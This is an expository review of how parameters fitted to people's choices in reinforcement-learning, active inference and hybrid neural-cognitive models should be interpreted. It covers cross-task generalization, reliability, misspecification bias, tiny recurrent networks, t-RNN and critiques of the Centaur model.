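A participant's fitted "preference" or "learning rate" may not measure a preference or a learning rate, even if the data were plentiful, one setting of the parameters explained them best, and a recovery test returned the right values. The recovery test can't rule this out, because it simulates participants from the same model that it then fits, and real people may make their choices in some other way.

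Most of the evidence on this problem comes from the simple reinforcement learning models that psychologists fit to people's choices. Despite the name, these models contain no neural networks, and many have only two to four parameters. They keep a running value for each option and update it after every result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is the learning rate. If a lever has a value of 0.5 and then pays 1, a participant with α = 0.1 raises the value to 0.55, and one with α = 0.8 raises it to 0.9. A high learning rate makes the latest result count for a lot, and a low one averages over many results. A softmax then turns the values into choices, and the decision temperature T sets how random they are, as in the two-lever agent:

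P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of left − value of right) / T))

If the left option has a value of 0.6 and the right option 0.4, the participant chooses left 88% of the time at a temperature T of 0.1 and 55% of the time at T = 1. Many papers report the inverse temperature, 1/T, which is high for people who choose consistently.

These models have no hidden states, so they aren't generative-model agents. But their parameters have the same kind of label, and researchers have tested those labels far more thoroughly than the ones in active inference models.

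### The same people in three tasks

If the learning rate is a characteristic of a person, someone who learns quickly in one task should also learn quickly in the next. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 291 people aged 8 to 30, who did three learning tasks in one session. The analysis covers the 247 who did well enough on all three.

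- In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies liked. A correct guess earned a reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and the butterflies' tastes never changed.
- In the box task, one of two boxes contained a coin 75% of the time and the other was always empty. The boxes swapped roles several times without warning.
- In the picture task, participants learned which of three buttons went with each picture, with two to five pictures at a time. The feedback was always accurate.

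The researchers compared many models for each task and selected the one that fitted best. The selected models shared some parameters but were not identical. The model for the picture task, for instance, also included a working memory that could hold a few recent answers.

| Average fitted value | Butterflies | Boxes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
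| Learning rate after no reward | set to 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Temperature | 0.095 | 0.33 | not comparable |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | not in the model | 0.19 |

The same people had a learning rate eleven times as high for boxes as for pictures. Parameter values varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

Learning rates could still be personal, because everyone might learn faster when the boxes keep switching while the fastest learners in one task remain the fastest in another. Eckstein and colleagues therefore used each person's parameter in one task to predict the same parameter in another, controlling for age. In the table below, a coefficient of 0.28 means that someone one standard deviation above average in one task is expected to be 0.28 standard deviations above average in the other.

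| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or random choice | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Learning rate after no reward | – | – | −0.12 (p = 0.058) |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 (not significant) | – |

Randomness of choice and the learning rate for rewards carried over a little, but only between similar tasks. The learning rate for failures did not carry over at all, and it changed with age in different directions. In the box task, it fell during childhood, reached its lowest point at about 13 to 15, and rose again. In the picture task, it rose steadily into early adulthood. A researcher who had run only one of these tasks would have drawn a confident conclusion about how teenagers learn from failure that the other task contradicts.

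Noisy estimates could also produce weak agreement between tasks. To check this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated participants who used the same parameters in every task and fitted their data in the same way. Every simulated parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. In most comparisons, real participants' parameters agreed significantly less across tasks than simulated ones did. One of the exceptions was the learning rate after a reward in the butterfly and box tasks, where the coefficient was only 0.13, so even identical learning rates may be hard to match across those two tasks.

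Some parameters also predicted parameters with different names. When the researchers predicted the butterfly learning rate from all the box parameters together, temperature, the learning rate after no reward, and the tendency to repeat a choice improved the prediction. The box learning rate after a reward, which has the same name as the butterfly parameter, contributed almost nothing (0.004). Two working-memory parameters from the picture task also predicted the butterfly learning rate, so it seems to reflect some memory as well as learning from reward.

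The parameters were more consistent as summaries of behaviour. People who repeated a choice after a reward had a high learning rate after rewards in both the butterfly and box tasks. People who switched after a failure had a high learning rate after failures in both the box and picture tasks. The labels described reasonably well what participants did in each task, but did not identify a fixed process inside the person.

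Eckstein and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". They suggest that people may adapt their learning to the task, that uncertainty may change how the brain learns, and that one parameter may cover several mental processes. Adaptation explains why learning rates were high for boxes that kept switching. It doesn't explain why the fitted rate was 0.03 in the picture task, where a wrong answer was conclusive and learning from it quickly would have helped. The working-memory part of that model probably accounted for the fast learning, so the learning rate captured only the slow learning that was left. If so, a fitted learning rate depends on the rest of the model as well as on the task. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate these influences, because each task had its own model.

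Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a newer and larger study, *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, which gave five tasks to 548 people online. Most parameters passed recovery tests easily. But parameters that should have measured the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated, apart from some inverse temperatures. The strongest correlation between two inverse temperatures was 0.23, or 0.35 when the researchers fitted both tasks in a single model to allow for noise. Learning rates did not correlate across tasks, but only two tasks had them, and one of those measured its parameters badly. Correlations with symptoms of depression and anxiety were around 0.1 at best.

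### Measuring the same person twice

If a parameter describes a lasting characteristic, its fitted value should also be similar when the same person repeats the task. Researchers measure this with test–retest reliability, usually the correlation between the estimates from the two sessions, where 1 is perfect.

In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested people twice, five weeks apart, on one of two tasks. Sixty-nine people did a two-armed bandit task, in which the better option in each pair stayed the same, and 47 did a reversal learning task, in which it changed. The researchers fitted the parameters separately for each person and hierarchically. They also simulated people whose parameters never changed, to find out how high the reliability could have been.

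| Parameter | Fitted separately | Fitted hierarchically | Simulated people who never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit: inverse temperature | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Bandit: learning rate for gains | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Bandit: learning rate for losses | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Reversal: inverse temperature | about 0 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Reversal: learning rate for gains | 0.11 | about 0 | 0.59 |
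| Reversal: learning rate for losses | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

(The simulated figures also come from hierarchical fits.)

Hierarchical fitting helped in most cases, but parameter estimates were still much less reliable for real people than for simulated ones. Participants' carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason, because short personality questionnaires in the same study had reliabilities between 0.68 and 0.93.

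Other studies report higher reliability. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports reliabilities of about 0.6 for both learning rates in a four-armed bandit task. In the study by Pike and colleagues, 115 people repeated the tasks after two weeks, and the average reliability was 0.43, or 0.64 when a single model was fitted to both sessions. Reliability can also vary widely within one task. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* found reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77 for most measures but −0.45 for the punishment learning rate.

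There is little evidence on models with hidden states. *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility* fitted a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces what people observe. This model is much closer to the two-lever agent than a model that keeps a running value. Among 49 people who did the task twice, its three parameters had reliabilities of roughly 0, 0.24 and 0.48, so an explicit model of hidden states evidently doesn't guarantee stable parameters.

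Sometimes a fitted parameter changes because the person has changed, but not in the way its name suggests. In the first experiment of *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, fitted sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, and then levelled off. Participants had presumably learned how the task worked, and probably had not come to care three times as much about points.

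High reliability wouldn't prove that a label is right, either, because a parameter can measure a stable habit other than the one it is named after. Many of the parameters that Pike and colleagues measured were reasonably stable over two weeks but unrelated to parameters with the same names in other tasks.

### When a missing mechanism hides under another name

A model is misspecified when it leaves out something that affects people's choices. Toyama, Katahira and Kunisato (2023) explain in *Examinations of Biases by Model Misspecification and Parameter Reliability of Reinforcement Learning* that the model's parameters absorb the effect of what was left out, which biases their values, so the omission doesn't simply show up as error.

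Perseverance, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its result, is an example. Suppose a participant values both levers at 0.5, has a temperature of 0.25 and learns at the same rate from success and failure (α = 0.5). After pulling the left lever, the participant will value it at 0.75 if rewarded and at 0.25 if not. Without perseverance, the probability of pulling left again would be 0.73 after a reward and 0.27 after no reward.

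If the participant also tends to repeat the last choice, strongly enough to add 1 to the log-odds of left, the probabilities become 0.88 after a reward and 0.50 after a blank. A model without perseverance has to reproduce these probabilities with learning rates alone. A probability of 0.50 implies that the blank changed nothing, so the fitted learning rate for failures is 0. At the correct temperature, a probability of 0.88 requires a learning rate for successes of 1. The fit therefore describes someone who learns only from success, but the participant learned equally from both. Because the model reproduces both probabilities exactly, a researcher can't detect the mistake from its accuracy.

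*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) showed the same effect in full simulations. Some simulated participants had equal learning rates of 0.5 and a tendency to persevere. Fitting a model without perseverance made them appear to learn more from good results than from bad ones. Conversely, fitting a model with perseverance but only one learning rate made simulated participants with no such tendency appear to persevere. Fitting a hybrid model with both mechanisms correctly distinguished the two kinds of participant.

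Several studies had reported that people learn more from good news than from bad, and interpreted this as a positivity bias. Sugawara and Katahira tested this interpretation by running a similar task with 143 people. The bias was clear with the usual model (t = 4.70), but vanished when they added perseverance that built up gradually over several choices (t = −0.54). Adding perseverance that depended only on the latest choice reduced the bias but didn't remove it, so a model that includes the right mechanism can still produce an error if the mechanism's form is slightly wrong. When they reanalysed two published datasets that had shown the bias, it remained in one.

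Forgetting can similarly be mistaken for indecision. If a participant's learned values drift back towards the middle from one choice to the next, the gap between the options shrinks and the choices look more random. A model without forgetting can fit these choices with a higher temperature, even though the cause is poor memory.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out mathematically which wrong assumptions about behaviour the standard models can tolerate when researchers use them to infer preferences. In practice, a researcher can test only the alternatives someone has thought of. Sugawara and Katahira, for example, could remove the false bias because they already suspected perseverance.

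### Describing any agent as an active inference agent

The problem is most general in active inference. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that any reinforcement learning agent that meets certain assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences.

The first assumption is that the agent and its environment change over time according to some probability distribution. The second is that the number of possible histories is countable. The third is that the agent is "precise", meaning that a sufficiently detailed description of the outside world determines everything the agent observes and does. Da Costa and colleagues argue that people and other large objects are precise because they obey classical mechanics.

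The proof starts from the probability that the agent will follow a certain plan. Da Costa and colleagues rewrite its negative logarithm using the rules of conditional probability. Because the outside world determines both observations and actions, two of the resulting terms cancel, which leaves

−log P(plan) = average of [log P(world | plan) − log P(world and observations)].

The right-hand side is an expected free energy, with risk measured over states. The first probability is the agent's prediction of what will happen under the plan, and the second is its preference.

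In the proof, the agent's preference for an outcome is the probability of that outcome when the agent behaves as it does. Consider a robot arm with a faulty joint, which pulls the left lever when the room is warm and the right lever when it is cold. The room is warm 72% of the time, and nothing else varies. The arm therefore pulls left only in a warm room, and the "preferred" distribution gives warm rooms a probability of 0.72. The free energy is −ln 0.72 = 0.33 for left and −ln 0.28 = 1.27 for right, and these values give exactly the right probabilities for the two pulls, 0.72 and 0.28. By this description, the arm prefers warm rooms, which would mislead an engineer trying to find the fault.

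Da Costa and colleagues state that they do not consider the agent's internal representations, and their result concerns only behaviour. It supports using active inference as a common language. If researchers can rewrite two different algorithms as predictions and preferences, they can compare the assumptions built into each. But the translation works for every agent that meets the result's assumptions, so being able to translate a particular agent is no evidence that the agent contains those predictions and preferences.

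Da Costa and colleagues' simulation of a T-shaped maze shows the same difficulty. One arm of the maze pays $1,000, the other costs $1,000, and a cue at the bottom shows which arm pays. The active inference agent visits the cue first because doing so is both safe and informative. An agent that maximises only the next reward has no reason to visit the cue, since every location has an expected reward of zero. But if the designer charges this agent $1 for staying in the middle and raises the loss to $1,001, it behaves exactly like the active inference agent. Da Costa and colleagues argue from this that tuning rewards by hand is a poor way to get cautious behaviour, since the right numbers would be hard to find in a complex environment. But the example also means that someone watching an agent in the maze couldn't tell whether it was avoiding uncertainty or just the charge for staying in the middle.

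### Parameters that designers set and parameters that researchers infer

None of this affects the two-lever agent's c in the same way, because a designer wrote c into the program. The program uses c to score each lever, and changing it from 2 to 4 changes what the agent does. Da Costa and colleagues also note that a user can encode an agent's goals explicitly in its world model. The label on c may still mislead people about the side effects of changing it, but c certainly exists and causes the agent's behaviour.

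A value of c inferred from a person's choices is a hypothesis about that person, and changing it changes only the model's prediction. A preference that someone attributes to a neural network because of how it plays is also a hypothesis. Testing either one requires an intervention. Researchers did this with the Sokoban networks by rewriting the channels that seemed to hold a plan, and the agent took another route. With people, an experimenter could double the payout, which should raise c without changing the learning rate or the initial belief. If all three change, the labels are wrong or the model is missing something.

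A fitted parameter can describe how a model works and still be only a hypothesis about the people whose behavior it was fitted to. In AIDA, the car-following model that Wei and colleagues fitted to highway traffic, the preferred gap is 18 m. Changing this value changes how the simulated car drives. But the drivers in the recordings may not have preferred that gap. They may have kept it out of habit, or because the traffic left them no choice.

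### What a context-bound parameter is good for

A parameter can be useful without describing a person's permanent nature. Someone simulating traffic on one highway needs a preferred gap that predicts driving on that highway, even if it doesn't predict how closely the same people stand in a queue. Eckstein and colleagues take this view of learning rates. They think researchers can keep fitting these models, but should interpret each parameter within its task and consider the differences between tasks when comparing studies.

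Some parameters may also generalize across tasks better than others. Randomness of choice generalized in both cross-task studies, though only modestly. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* reports that one kind of exploration does too, but in that study the reliability of the separate exploration parameters over six weeks ranged from 0.11 to 0.51.

A parameter's usefulness has to be shown in the setting where people will rely on it. Pike and colleagues recommend that researchers choose between models by parameter recovery and reliability as well as fit. In their reward task, the best-fitting model had slightly less reliable parameters than one of its rivals, so someone who needed a stable measurement could reasonably have picked that rival.

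The evidence required also depends on how the parameter will be used. A parameter with the wrong name can still be used to predict more of the same behaviour if it works on new data from the same setting, but the name matters when predicting what happens after a change. In the two-lever example, the fit that left out perseverance reproduced the participant's choices perfectly. But a coach who trusted that fit would try to teach the participant to pay attention to failures. The participant already does this, and merely has a habit of pulling the same lever again.

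## How much prediction do meaningful parameters give up, and can hybrids win it back?

In the lever example, the model without perseverance mislabelled the participant's habits but reproduced the choices exactly. Real models with few parameters usually also fail to predict some of the behaviour. Researchers can measure how much by training a flexible neural network on the same choices and comparing its predictions with the small model's.

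They train these networks to predict recorded choices, not to earn reward, so the comparisons are with behaviour cloning and not with deep RL.

Handcrafted models of cognition typically have fewer than 20 parameters, which researchers usually fit to each person, while deep networks have between a thousand and a billion (Ma and Peters, 2020, *A neural network walks into a lab*). Modelling a person with a deep network can mean replacing one black box with another, and Ma and Peters suggested combining the two kinds of model instead.

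### Held-out likelihood and the noise ceiling

A model of choice assigns a probability to each option. Its held-out likelihood is the probability it assigns to choices that weren't used to fit it, so a large network can't score well just by memorising its training data. Researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities, and some then convert the average back into a typical probability per choice. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three choices a person made, this score would be the cube root of their product, or 0.43.

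No model can score 1 if people's choices are partly random. The two-lever agent with c = 2 and a belief of 0.8 pulls left first with probability 0.72. Over the first pulls of many such agents, a model that used this exact probability would score only 0.55, and a coin toss would score 0.50. A model with c wrongly set to 4 would score 0.51, which is only 0.04 below the best possible score but loses most of the possible improvement over a coin toss.

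The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach. Nobody knows the ceiling for real people, so researchers estimate it with a flexible network. If the network predicts much better than the small model, the small model is probably missing something. If both predict equally badly, the remaining error may be noise.

Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, tested this reasoning on simulated agents. They simulated 100 agents with each of three models of a two-step decision task, then fitted all three models and a recurrent network to every agent. The network always predicted second best, behind only the model that had produced the choices. They then tested whether a hypothetical laboratory that knew only one of the three models could tell which agents it described. Comparing the model's score with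 the network's gave the right answer for 86% of the agents, compared with 70% when a simpler statistical model replaced the network.

They also applied the method to 54 people. The standard model of the task predicted people with lower IQ scores somewhat less well. The recurrent network predicted everyone better, and its advantage did not depend on IQ. This suggests that people with lower scores were harder to predict because they chose more randomly, not because the model described them less well. However, 54 people is a small sample for showing that a difference is absent. Ger and colleagues also caution against treating a network's performance as the best possible, because a network can miss patterns too, especially in tasks with complicated rules.

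### Replacing one part of a model at a time

The most systematic measurement comes from *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average reward drifted over time, so a good option could become a bad one. Each block had 150 choices, and every participant got a different reward schedule in each block. The final dataset contains 617,871 choices.

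The first step was to find the best handcrafted model among 48 variants. The winner, Best RL, updates the value of the chosen option with the usual learning-rate rule plus a small constant offset. Values also decay towards a starting level at a fixed rate. The model adds a bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice, and a softmax turns the totals into choice probabilities. Its six parameters are the learning rate, the offset, the starting level, the decay rate, the size of the bonus or penalty, and the inverse temperature of the softmax.

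An unrestricted recurrent network was at the other extreme. It received the last choice and its reward and could remember anything about the past. The researchers also built three hybrids between these extremes. All three kept Best RL's separate modules for learning from rewards and from past actions, its decay of values, and its method of adding the two modules' outputs, but replaced the equations inside the modules with small neural networks.

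The hybrids differ in what information the modules can use. RL-ANN (ANN stands for artificial neural network) has the same information as Best RL but can learn any update rule. Context-ANN can also use the values of the other options, so it can treat a payout of 50 as good if the others seem to pay 10 and bad if they seem to pay 90. Memory-ANN gives each module its own recurrent memory.

The researchers trained every model on 690 people, used 86 others to choose settings such as network size, and tested them on a further 86.

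| Model | What the reward module can use | Score on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | latest reward and the option's old value, in a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | the same, in any equation | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | also the values of all the options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | latest reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | no separate modules | 68.3% |

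Each score is the typical probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, according to the formula Eckstein and colleagues used, although they describe it as the percentage of choices predicted correctly. Guessing among four options would score 25%. The gap between Best RL and the unrestricted network is 7.7 points, which compounds over a block. The network makes a typical sequence of 150 choices tens of millions of times more probable than Best RL does.

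RL-ANN closed almost none of this gap, and its small lead over Best RL could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The update rule it learned was nearly a straight line, like the handcrafted one. So the handcrafted equation was about as good as any equation could be with the same inputs, and this result suggests that a curved learning rule would not have helped much.

Letting the modules take the other options into account closed about three-fifths of the gap, and giving them a memory closed the rest. Memory-ANN and the unrestricted network did not differ significantly (p = 0.75). Memory-ANN still has to keep rewards and actions separate and update every option by the same rule, but these restrictions apparently did not make its predictions worse in this task.

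### What the memory does

In Best RL, a reward of 60 moves an option's old value part of the way towards 60. In Memory-ANN, the new value depends on the reward and the state of the memory, not on the option's old value. The old value can't be recovered from the memory either, because the reward module has no information about which option gave the reward. People in this task may therefore have no learning rate in the usual sense.

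Eckstein and colleagues studied the reward module by feeding it chosen rewards and memory states and recording the values it produced. High rewards always give high values, along an S-shaped curve whose shape depends on the memory. The largest component of the memory's variation controls how steep the curve is. They call this component reward sensitivity, because when the curve is steep, a difference of a few points strongly affects what the model does next. Reward sensitivity rises a little after high rewards and falls a little after low ones. It also correlated with how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times.

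Other components follow only the last few rewards or average over the whole history. The memory also changes during a block, so the same reward produces a lower value early in the block than later. This would make people explore at first and settle down afterwards.

To check whether the models behave like people, the researchers let each one play the task by itself. One test concerned two successive rewards from the same option. If the value starts at 50 and the learning rate is 0.5, rewards of 80 and then 60 leave a value of 62.5, while rewards of 40 and then 60 leave 52.5. A model that keeps running averages is therefore more likely to choose the option whose payouts are falling. People were more likely to stay with an option whose payouts were rising. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this preference, but Best RL and RL-ANN did not.

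People's choices also had more structure from one trial to the next than the simpler models produced.

| Average | People | RL-ANN | Context-ANN | Memory-ANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a run of the same choice | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Number of cycles through all four options | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

People seem to stay with a good option for a while and then quickly sample each of the four in turn. Memory-ANN came closest on both measures but still produced too few of these cycles.

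Memory-ANN adds the contributions of reward and habit together, so a person can see how much of a choice comes from each. But unlike in Best RL, the rule that produces each contribution is inside a network. Researchers attached the label "reward sensitivity" after training, as others did with the channels of the Sokoban agents. They tested the label by changing the memory and watching the values change, but it is still a hypothesis about people.

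### Learning the rule or learning the person

Networks with a memory have an unfair advantage in this comparison, as in much of this research. Best RL used one set of six parameters for all participants, although some people surely learn faster or choose more randomly than others. The networks also used one set of weights for everyone, but a network with a memory can use a person's first choices to adjust its later predictions to that person.

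*Excessive Flexibility?* (Katahira, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated participants. All followed the same simple learning model, but half had a learning rate of 0.1 and half had one of 0.9. Katahira fitted that model to the whole group with a single learning rate, and trained a recurrent network on the same data. The network predicted better, even though the learning model had exactly the right equations. After about 20 choices, the network had inferred which learning rate a participant had. When Katahira instead fitted the learning model to each participant separately, it predicted at least as well as the network.

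A network's lead over a small model with shared parameters is therefore weak evidence that the small model lacks a mechanism. A small model can also match the network and still lack one. In another simulation, participants learned at different rates from good and bad results, but a model that ignored this difference predicted about as well as the network when fitted to each participant separately. A researcher who took the network's score as the best achievable would have stopped there and missed the difference in learning rates.

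This matters for the hybrids because such adaptation depends on memory. RL-ANN stores little more than its current values, while Memory-ANN can also store information about the kind of person whose choices it is predicting. Some of the gain from adding memory could therefore come from identifying individual differences. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge this. In their further analyses, such differences did not account for the main results, but they can't rule out that the differences contributed. Individual differences can't easily explain the preference for improving options, since a running average favours options with falling payouts at any learning rate between 0 and 1.

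Shrinking the network doesn't stop it from adapting to individuals, since networks with only two or three units could already do so in Katahira's simulations. Stopping the training early prevented this adaptation in one simulation, but in another it also kept the network from learning the rule that all the participants shared. When people have done several sessions, researchers can fit the small model to each person on one session and test it on another.

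### Networks with a handful of units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, mostly avoid this problem by using a separate network for each animal or person. They also make each network small enough that researchers can plot its entire memory.

Each unit holds one number that changes from choice to choice. The two-lever agent also has one such number, its belief b, while c stays fixed. Ji-An and colleagues compared networks with classical models that have equally many of these changing numbers. The networks are small only by this count, since a network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, while a classical model has 2 to 10 parameters.

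The eight datasets came from six tasks. Monkeys, mice and rats chose between two actions whose chances of reward switched without warning. In some versions, an action was likely but not certain to lead to the place where the reward was, and in one version those probabilities also switched. Humans did a three-option version of the switching task, a four-option task with drifting payouts, and a two-stage task with six actions.

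In the animal tasks, the best networks had one to four units and predicted as well as larger ones. They also predicted better than all of the more than 30 classical models, including ones that learn values, plan or update beliefs by Bayes' rule. The human tasks needed 5 to 20 units, though even networks with two to four units beat classical models with the same amount of memory. The researchers call some of the improvements "numerically modest".

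The networks' advantage depends on having enough data. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 choices from an animal to predict better than the classical models, and it did worse than them with fewer. The human participants had made only 150 to 200 choices each, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large "teacher" network on all the participants, then trained a small "student" network for each person to copy the teacher's probabilities for that person. In a test on one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. The student networks' success with people therefore depends partly on data from the other participants, and fitting a classical model hierarchically would give it some of the same benefit.

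With only five hours of driving data, AIDA predicted about as well as small behavior-cloning networks. Small models are therefore not always less accurate than neural networks, but they are when there is enough data to train a good network.

### Reading a network from a plot

A network with one unit can be plotted on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the current preference, as the log-odds of choosing left over right. The vertical axis shows how much that preference changes after a result. Each possible result, such as "chose left, no reward", has its own curve. Where a curve crosses zero, that result no longer changes the preference.

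The two-lever agent and a model that learns values produce different curves. The two-lever agent treats a blank from the left lever exactly like a reward from the right one, and its belief changes little when it is already strong. A reward from the right lever lowers a belief of 0.99 in the left lever only to 0.92, but it lowers a belief of 0.50 to 0.10. A model that learns values reacts most strongly when a reward is least expected, and repeated blanks leave it indifferent between the levers, whereas they lead the two-lever agent to favor the other lever.

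For a monkey in the switching task, the one-unit network's curves looked much more like those of a value learner. Unrewarded choices moved the monkey towards indifference, and unexpected rewards changed its preference a lot. Ji-An and colleagues also found features that none of the classical models they compared had. For example, the curves bent, which means the speed of learning depended on the current preference.

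For networks with two units, the researchers draw a map with one axis per unit and arrows that show where each result moves the network. The map for the same task unexpectedly showed that the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as it does in many classical models that include forgetting.

Suppose the monkey values the left option at 0.8 and the right at 0.5. It chooses left and gets nothing, and the value of left moves halfway to its target. If the target is zero, left falls to 0.4 and the monkey now prefers right. If the target is the value of the right option, left falls only to 0.65 and the monkey still slightly prefers it. In that case, repeated failures would bring the monkey closer to indifference but would never make it prefer right.

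When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted better than models with the usual forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. They had found the mechanism in the network and could then write it as an ordinary equation with a named parameter.

Drawings no longer work for networks with more than two units, so the researchers approximate each change in preference by a weighted sum of the current preferences. This summary is readable, but it leaves out curves and interactions. For the 5 to 20 units needed to model people, it is much less complete than a plot of a one-unit network.

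They also applied their method to a network trained to earn reward rather than to predict anyone's choices. Earlier researchers had concluded from its behaviour in the two-stage task that it planned with a learned model of the task. Its plotted preferences looked more like those of an agent that updates a belief by Bayes' rule, with small deviations. The same plots can therefore help people interpret a deep RL agent, at least in a task this simple.

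### A network that outputs named parameters

Another design keeps the parameters of a theory but lets them change from one choice to the next. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (Ger, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024), a recurrent network called t-RNN takes a person's choices and rewards as input. After each choice, it estimates parameters such as the learning rate and predicts the next choice.

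Nobody knows a real person's learning rate, so the researchers trained the network on 2,000 simulated agents that each made 1,000 choices between two options. An agent's parameters jumped to new values at random moments, so the network had to learn to detect changes. The researchers then fixed the weights and applied the network to people without further fitting. This resembles CogFormerV2's amortised estimation, except that the estimates here can change within a session.

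t-RNN predicted the choices of 30 new simulated agents better than both a standard fit with fixed parameters and a statistical filter that assumes parameters drift slowly. It also estimated the inverse temperature more accurately than either, but its estimates of the learning rate were not significantly better.

Ger and colleagues tested t-RNN on two existing human datasets. The first had 101 people, of whom 33 had bipolar disorder, 34 had depression and 34 had neither. Overall, t-RNN predicted their choices better than the model with fixed parameters. This improvement came from the two patient groups, with no clear difference for the healthy participants (p = 0.36). A recurrent network trained directly on people predicted choices better than t-RNN. The estimated tendency to repeat choices varied more in the bipolar group than in the healthy one. In the second dataset, with 44 people, t-RNN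 again predicted choices better than the fixed-parameter model, and the directly trained network had no significant advantage over t-RNN (p = 0.12).

The parameter names in t-RNN's output call for some caution. In the second dataset, the researchers looked at 32 occasions when someone who had been choosing the better option, and had just been rewarded for it, switched to the worse one. On average, the estimate of the random exploration parameter fell from 2.1 to 1.4, and a lower value means more random choice. But the switch itself caused the fall, so a person who switched by mistake would probably have got much the same estimate as one who wanted to check the other option. A parameter that can change after every choice can describe almost any streak of behaviour, so it explains less than a fixed parameter that predicts new behaviour.

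A second recurrent layer predicts the next choice from the network's intermediate estimates and the latest choice and reward, without putting the estimated parameters into the theory's equations. Good predictions are therefore only indirect evidence that the estimates are right. However, the network learned to predict choices using only agents that follow the theory.

That is also its main limitation. Ger and colleagues acknowledge that t-RNN may predict badly if people choose in a way that none of the simulated agents did. t-RNN also gives a single value for each parameter, with no margin of error. Rmus and colleagues examined the first problem in a related network that estimates fixed parameters. They trained it on simulated agents with no tendency to repeat choices and tested it on agents that had one. Both the network and standard fitting recovered the other parameters reasonably well,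 so in this test the network was about as vulnerable to a wrong model as standard fitting.

### Centaur and its critics

All these networks learn one task at a time, whereas Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, predicts choices in many experiments. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in words. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than models designed for the individual experiments, and it also worked on some tasks that were not in its training data.

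Critics questioned whether Centaur used information about the experiments at all. People's choices are often repetitive, so a model could predict them well by continuing the pattern of a participant's earlier answers. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when it saw only those answers, and Liu and Ding found that it lost little accuracy without the instructions. Each pair tested four experiments. If the same holds for the other experiments, Centaur's score is a poor guide to what a theory of the task should be able to predict.

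Oh and Gobet investigated this in August 2026 with fourteen much smaller models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Like Binz and colleagues, they trained these on Psych-101 by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. They measured the average negative log-probability per choice, in nats (lower is better).

Training on human choices improved prediction far more than increasing model size did. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better). The 14-billion-parameter version improved on that by only 0.019. With enough added weights, the 0.6-billion model matched a reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524.

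They then removed information from the descriptions of 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained.

| What the model could see | Share of its advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| everything | 1.00 |
| no instructions | 0.84 |
| placeholders such as "some points" instead of stimuli and results | −0.12 |
| earlier choices only | −0.26 |

(The last two versions included a minimal instruction that listed the possible answers.)

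The models clearly relied on what participants saw and the results they got. But the negative numbers mean the models did worse than guessing. Missing information alone should not cause that, so the altered descriptions, which were unlike anything in the models' training, probably also misled them. The test shows what information these models use, but not how well a model trained only on earlier choices could have predicted the same people's choices.

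Another test shuffled the order of past trials. This barely changed the predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, a task in which the order of trials carries no information. It did change them in an experiment where each offer depended on the previous answer.

The models did much worse on 18 new experiments. Only three of the fourteen beat the best ordinary language model, which had no training on human choices. Larger models did better on these experiments, although size hardly matters for familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend using the models as noise ceilings only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

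Even there, the ceiling is uncertain. Large and small models could score similarly because only noise is left to predict, or because they share a training method that limits them all. More data also still helped slightly, with the last doubling of the training set improving the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.008 nats.
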